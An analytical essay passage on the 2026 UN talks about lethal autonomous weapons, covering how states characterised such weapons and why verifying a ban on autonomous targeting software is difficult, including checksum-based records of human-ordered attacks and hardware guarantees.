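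The December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The word "identify" had only just returned to the text. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that some participants feared it would narrow the scope, since a state might claim that its weapon did not identify anything because a person had loaded a list of target types beforehand. The chair's team added a sub-paragraph to address this concern.

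According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the final version of the paragraph on the last day. It covers weapons based on what they are "capable of", not their primary function or the purpose of their design. The group had considered proposals based on design but did not adopt them. A weapon is also covered if people choose only a category of targets and the machine picks the objects within it. This does not apply if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified.

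That exception resembles the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and it caused much argument. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier in the same week, Ireland's delegate called it a loophole. The delegate argued that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", to ensure that a person had chosen each one.

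Delegates also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea suggested adding lethal force to the main sentence. Panama objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian property. New Zealand's delegate took "lethal" to describe what a weapon can do, so a weapon could still be lethal if a particular use only damaged an object. If that reading is right, the Phalanx in automatic mode appears to be a LAWS at the UN, although it is not one in Schörnig's chapter. People who use the same abbreviation may therefore mean different sets of weapons.

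States agreed on the characterisation but not on control. A Reuters story in ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control". Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that such wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate wanted to let each state decide the forms of control. A government could accept the phrase on these terms without changing its weapons.

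The first tier fared worse. In its paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said that a future treaty would still have to add, among other elements, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Schörnig calls these weapons LAWS.

### Has anyone fielded them?

Schörnig wrote in 2019 that, according to experts, nobody had yet fielded a weapon of this kind. Only evidence of machines choosing to attack people would contradict him. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states that countries already develop and use weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, but that was equally true in 2019, because ships already carried Phalanx guns.

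Such evidence exists but is thin. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that the drones had picked out people by themselves. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that campaigners now say armies have tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that activists say drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances, and adds that such drones have not been widely deployed. These campaigners and activists want a ban, and their claims rarely include technical details. The claims are consistent with what IISS heard about one Ukrainian system, though it could not confirm that account in much detail either.

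The confident denial in the 2019 statement is therefore out of date. It is plausible that autonomous weapons have been used against people in isolated cases, but routine use remains undocumented. The question is much simpler under the UN's capability test, because a drone that can attack by itself counts as an autonomous weapon even if its owner has always flown it by remote control.

### Definitions or political will

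The events of autumn 2026 make the missing definition a much less convincing explanation for the lack of progress in Geneva, though it was a convenient one for years. By September, more than 70 states regarded the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group then adopted its report, including the characterisation, by consensus. At the CCW's Review Conference in November, seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that negotiations begin.

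Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early on Saturday 21 November, the 128 member countries decided to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with a report from the experts due in 2028. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, they used that verb because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The instrument may be binding or optional. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

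Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could even improve compliance with the law of war, objections that rewording the characterisation would not have answered. According to two EU diplomats whom Stanciuc cites from Politico, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Schörnig and Sauer had named Israel and Japan as difficult cases a year earlier, and they attribute the resistance to what states think they would lose. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon that governments could give up without losing much, whereas militaries compare autonomy to the change from horses to the combustion engine.

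Definitions still matter, partly because states use them to fight over the same interests. A test based on a weapon's design would have let a government exempt a capable weapon by declaring a different purpose for it. States may have accepted the September wording because so little depended on it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Türkiye's statement supports that doubt. Türkiye called the paragraph merely descriptive, denied that the group's work should lead to a binding treaty, and ruled out any reading that would require states to share source code or training data. If the paragraph ever decides which weapons a state must give up, its delegates will probably reopen every phrase. Ireland's delegate had called it "futile" to look for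 a watertight characterisation before negotiations, and it is hard to see how states could find one without knowing what they would have to give up.

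## Why software is hard to verify, and what could be checked instead

Even if states agreed on a definition, they would still have to check that everyone followed the rule. Schörnig expects the established methods to fail for three reasons. Software can change what a weapon does without changing the number of weapons. A forbidden function is hard to find in code and easy to remove before an inspection. And developers may not fully understand a system that has learned from data. The only remedy he describes, in a single paragraph, is a proposal to check attacks afterwards.

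### Counting machines that software can change

Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 armed drones, and each drone needs its own pilot. A country with 30 pilots on duty can attack with only 30 drones at a time. If a software update then lets the drones select and attack targets on their own, the country can attack with all 100, but inspectors would still count 100 drones. This was much less of a problem for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, because nobody could triple the strength of a tank force overnight without adding tanks.

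Schörnig's own example is the pilotless jet, which could turn at 20 g instead of the 6 to 8 g that a pilot can bear. The radius of a turn is roughly the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration. At 250 metres per second this gives

8 g: 250² ÷ (8 × 9.81) ≈ 800 metres

20 g: 250² ÷ (20 × 9.81) ≈ 320 metres.

The aircraft turns in well under half the space. But Schörnig also writes that, without a pilot, the strength of the frame limits the g-forces the aircraft can take. Engineers had little reason to build existing jets for 20 g when nobody on board could survive it, so a jet converted with a plug-in module would probably gain much less agility than a newly designed one.

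His claim that pilotless jets would outfly anti-aircraft missiles, which he bases only on a conversation, is probably too strong. A jet that begins a 20 g turn one second before impact moves about 98 metres sideways in that second, against 39 metres at 8 g. A missile that reacts after 0.3 seconds has 0.7 seconds to cover the same distance, so it needs about 41 g to follow the first jet and 16 g to follow the second. But a missile has no pilot to limit its turns either, and many missiles only need to explode close to the target. Pilotless jets would put air defences under pressure to improve, without necessarily making them useless.

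The update is therefore the better example, because it needs no new airframe and changes the property that a treaty on autonomous weapons would regulate.

### Inspecting the code

If counting is not enough, inspectors could try to read the software. Altmann and Sauer think no state would allow this for its weapons, and Schörnig describes two ways to cheat if one did. Programmers can hide a routine in the code. It might switch on only after a certain date or at certain coordinates, so that the drone behaves correctly in every test. Or the air force can install the forbidden function just before a mission and remove it afterwards, which Altmann and Sauer expect to take only minutes. Even a code review that found every hidden routine couldn't rule out a later update.

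The outside of the machine is only a little more informative. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone. But a drone with a radio link may also be able to attack without it. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, narrows the problem to whether a machine contains an AI and which functions that AI could command. This helps if the onboard computer isn't connected to the trigger, but on a remotely controlled drone it usually is, because it relays the pilot's orders to the weapon.

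A ban on all armed unmanned vehicles could be verified without checking software, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers such a ban the best solution for verification but no longer a realistic one, since too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up.

Cheating on a large scale may be harder than cheating on a single drone, because a military that wants to rely on autonomous weapons in a war has to test them first. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expected large test programmes to be difficult to conceal. This was a good argument in 2013, but it is weaker now because militaries can do more of their testing in simulators, where satellites can't see it. In 2020, for example, an AI beat a US Air Force pilot five to nil in a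 simulated dogfight. Militaries still need field trials as well.

### Checking trained models

Machine learning makes even full access less useful. An inspector can search an ordinary program for the instruction that releases a weapon and read its conditions, but in a trained neural network those conditions are spread over a huge set of numbers that no programmer wrote. Schörnig points out that developers themselves struggle to understand what their system has learned, and an outside inspector can hardly do better. Biased training data can also add behaviour nobody intended, so a government might break an agreement without knowing it.

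This problem was unsolved in 2019 and still is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares it with a case from the 1987 missile treaty. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent test. The closest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network into parts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that it does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

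Much recent work on verification concerns large AI models in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of these centres as possible today, although it takes many people and cannot be continuous. The same survey cites an assessment that audits able to detect active deception are not yet feasible. This work also applies poorly to drones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A program that recognises tanks can run on a chip inside the drone, so a regime that monitors data centres could easily miss it.

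### Checking attacks afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, accepted in 2013 that nobody could verify the absence of an autonomous mode. They proposed to verify something else, namely that a person had ordered each attack. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and which commands the operator gave. It also films the operator's hands and the console, and stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
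2. A tamper-proof device at the station computes a checksum of the part of the record around the attack and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone may know how it works.
3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and logs its time, together with a checksum of the weapon's own data. Right after the attack, it also receives the station's checksum by radio.
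4. Inspectors from an international body visit from time to time, test the boxes and copy the checksums. The records themselves stay with the state.
5. If there is good reason to suspect an autonomous attack, the body asks for the record, computes the checksum again and compares it with the deposited one.

The checksum has to be a cryptographic hash because simpler checksums would be easy to forge. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a value beginning with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning with 185f8db3. Nobody can reconstruct a long record from its hash value, and there is no known practical way to create a second record with the same value.

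Schörnig's summary covers the recording, the deposit and the comparison, but leaves out the second box and the inspections, which matter in two of the four cases below. Leaving them out also makes the scheme sound less intrusive than it is, because foreign inspectors would need access to consoles and armed drones.

| Case | Result of the checksum comparison | What the 2013 paper adds |
|---|---|---|
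| Honest record | Values match | Nothing needed |
| Record altered later | Values differ, so the change comes to light | Nothing needed |
| Attack never recorded | No value to compare | Registration of weapons, a box on the weapon that logs each shot, inspections |
| Record false from the start | Values match, so the lie goes unnoticed | Video of the operator's hands, personal keys, matching times on console and weapon |

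Suppose a drone fires at 14:03:07 on a command given two seconds earlier. If the state has kept the record intact, its checksum matches the deposited one, and the international body can watch the operator choose the target. If an officer has since inserted a command that nobody gave, the checksums differ. The mismatch proves tampering but doesn't show what the original record contained. The state could also say that it had lost the record. The deposited checksum would prove that the record had existed, so a treaty would have to specify the consequences of losing one.

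If nobody recorded the attack at the control station, inspectors would have to rely on the recorder on the weapon. They might find a shot at 14:03:07, for example, with no matching command. This check works for registered weapons that come back, but not for a secret stock of drones or any drone that destroys itself in the attack. Altmann suggested in 2024 that self-destructing weapons should send their data to the control station before they strike, but he added that the rules for them still had to be worked out. The gap has become much more serious since 2013 because so much of the fighting in Ukraine now involves one-way drones.

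The hardest case is a record that is false from the start. Software could select the target and generate the command while a soldier presses a button for the camera. The checksum would still match, because it only shows that the file hasn't changed since the checksum was made. The extra measures make this fraud laborious, because the forger must have the false record ready within seconds of the attack and it must agree with the data from the weapon. But the measures don't rule it out, and Altmann conceded in 2024 that cheating and countermeasures still needed systematic study.

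Jamming could make an honest state look guilty. The station's checksum has to reach the weapon by radio, and if an enemy cuts the link just after the operator gives the order, the missing code would look like evidence of an autonomous attack. A dishonest state could also blame jamming whenever a code is missing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI, also notes that an autonomous military system may act where communications have failed, and alongside allies' systems. In a joint operation, one state may hold the operator's record and another the weapon's.

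In Altmann's 2024 version, the international body could check randomly chosen attacks as well as those that prompt accusations. It should also hear about suspicious patterns, such as reactions too fast for a person or more separate groups of drones than a state has operators to control. Random checks can be quite effective. If 1 percent of a state's recorded attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one violation. With 300 checks, the chance rises to 95 percent. Inspectors would still have to recognise the violation, and the sample would exclude unrecorded attacks.

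Altmann calls the extra cost negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. That is plausible for an aircraft-sized drone like the Reaper, but doubtful for cheap quadcopters that an army buys by the hundred thousand and uses up within weeks. The deposited data are also less secure than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. They write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but each checksum comes with a time, so the thief would learn how many attacks a state had carried out and when.

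### What a button press proves

Even a perfect record of a command can't show whether the person who pressed the button thought about it first, and automation bias gives good reason to doubt that operators always do. Gubrud and Altmann raised this problem when they asked whether, under the Pentagon's definition, an operator facing a single group of possible targets could "just say 'Go'".

They proposed strict standards. The operator would have to take one unmistakable action to select the target, if there was any doubt about which one was meant, and another to start the attack. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. Few modern forces could meet that last condition. The crew of a frigate that tracks 1,000 objects at once depends on the computer to identify the ones that matter.

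Records can still provide indirect evidence. If one operator approved 20 attacks in a minute, an average of three seconds each, an inspector could see a problem without knowing what the operator was thinking. Inspectors could also check the stored video to see whether the picture was good enough to identify anyone.

Such records would miss mistakes like the one behind a strike in Minab, Iran. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school there, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that blamed a targeting failure. The Pentagon's Maven system had probably used old data that still listed the school as a military site, and the people involved deferred to it. A log would presumably have been accurate in showing a human decision at the end of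 that process, but it would have been little help in finding the actual mistake.

### Reassurance before an attack

Checking afterwards suits the law of war better than it suits Schörnig's main concern, stability. A government in a crisis wants to know immediately whether the drones across the border can attack on their own, and the prospect of finding out a year later gives it no reason to wait. The risk of exposure may deter some cheating, but a state that expects to win with a surprise attack has less to fear from an inquiry. Gubrud and Altmann accordingly claimed only that their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at "nonstrategic military targets", and expected that strategic threats might need stronger ones. Schörnig does not mention this restriction.

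*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is mainly about AI chips for data centres that can prove what computations they have run or block forbidden ones. States might put similar chips into drones to assure one another in advance that an attack requires a human in the loop. A chip that enforces this rule would be more valuable than one that only reports, which would give weak reassurance because its owner could stop the reports at any moment.

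According to the proposal, the application to weapons is "still quite speculative". Somebody would have to translate a diplomatic promise into a rule that a chip can check. The owner must not be able to swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, even though it would have physical possession of the drone and a strong incentive to try. Other states must be able to confirm this without learning too much about the rest of the drone, which recreates the full verification dilemma.

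### Agreements without strict verification

Schörnig concedes that arms control does not always need verification, so his pessimism is not decisive. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. None of these bans has compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight.

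These figures show that states sign such agreements, but they don't show that the agreements hold when the stakes are high. An army can give up expanding bullets with little disadvantage, but it could lose a battle by keeping a promise about autonomy that its enemy had broken. Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight fragile. Their closest parallel for military AI is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never adopted a verification protocol after major powers blocked one in 2001.

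Governments may use the difficulty of verification as an excuse. Altmann says this happened in earlier arms control debates, and he is right that "unverifiable" can mean different things. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but it also recommended work on ways to verify it.

A more useful response is to change what the rule covers. Altmann and Sauer want to regulate a military practice instead of stockpiles, and Schörnig and Sauer want rules on specific uses of weapons. The UN talks have moved in the same direction. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the September session, praises the draft for combining prohibitions with regulations and for emphasizing the human role.

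Rules on use remove the need to count drones, but much of the verification problem remains, since compliance has to be checked on the battlefield instead of in the depot. How difficult this is depends on the rule. If autonomous attacks in towns were banned, outsiders could often use wreckage, video and witnesses to establish where a drone struck and what it hit, and so identify which incidents to examine. They would still need the operator's records to learn whether the attack was autonomous. A ban on using any armed drone in a certain area would be easier to check, but it would also forbid remotely controlled attacks, which most armies want to keep.

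### New tools for inspectors

Schörnig's later work is more hopeful about technology than the chapter is. He and Sauer describe drones that take samples in places too dangerous for people, and underwater drones that enter flooded buildings. AI can search trade data for signs of a secret weapons programme, spot new construction on satellite images and help distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. In an internal poll at the International Atomic Energy Agency, 86 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that AI could help with surveillance of nuclear sites.

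Nearly all these examples involve physical traces, such as buildings, shipments or shock waves, and they strengthen arms control where it already works fairly well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a method that would apply directly to software, "zero-knowledge code review", among those that AI could make possible. Ideally, the reviewing system would tell inspectors only whether the code breaks a rule, without showing them the code. That could make inspections much more acceptable to a military, but it would not prevent an update after the review. The same publication also recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These methods are old-fashioned but may suit this problem better, since programmers and maintenance crews would know about a forbidden update that leaves no visible trace.

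Opacity is also a problem when inspectors use AI tools. A state accused on the basis of an algorithm's output may reject a conclusion that nobody can explain. Schörnig and Sauer report that most commentators therefore want AI to assist human inspectors, not replace them.

They wrote in 2025 that new technology is unlikely to compensate for missing trust between states. This is convincing in that no device works if governments refuse to install it, but trust does not have to come first. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other when they agreed to inspect each other's missiles. Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to find out about it. Fear of autonomous weapons could produce similar conditions, but compliance would be harder to prove. Governments could prove that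 they had scrapped missiles by letting inspectors watch. There is so far no comparable way for a government that has kept autonomy out of its drones to prove that it will not add it tomorrow.
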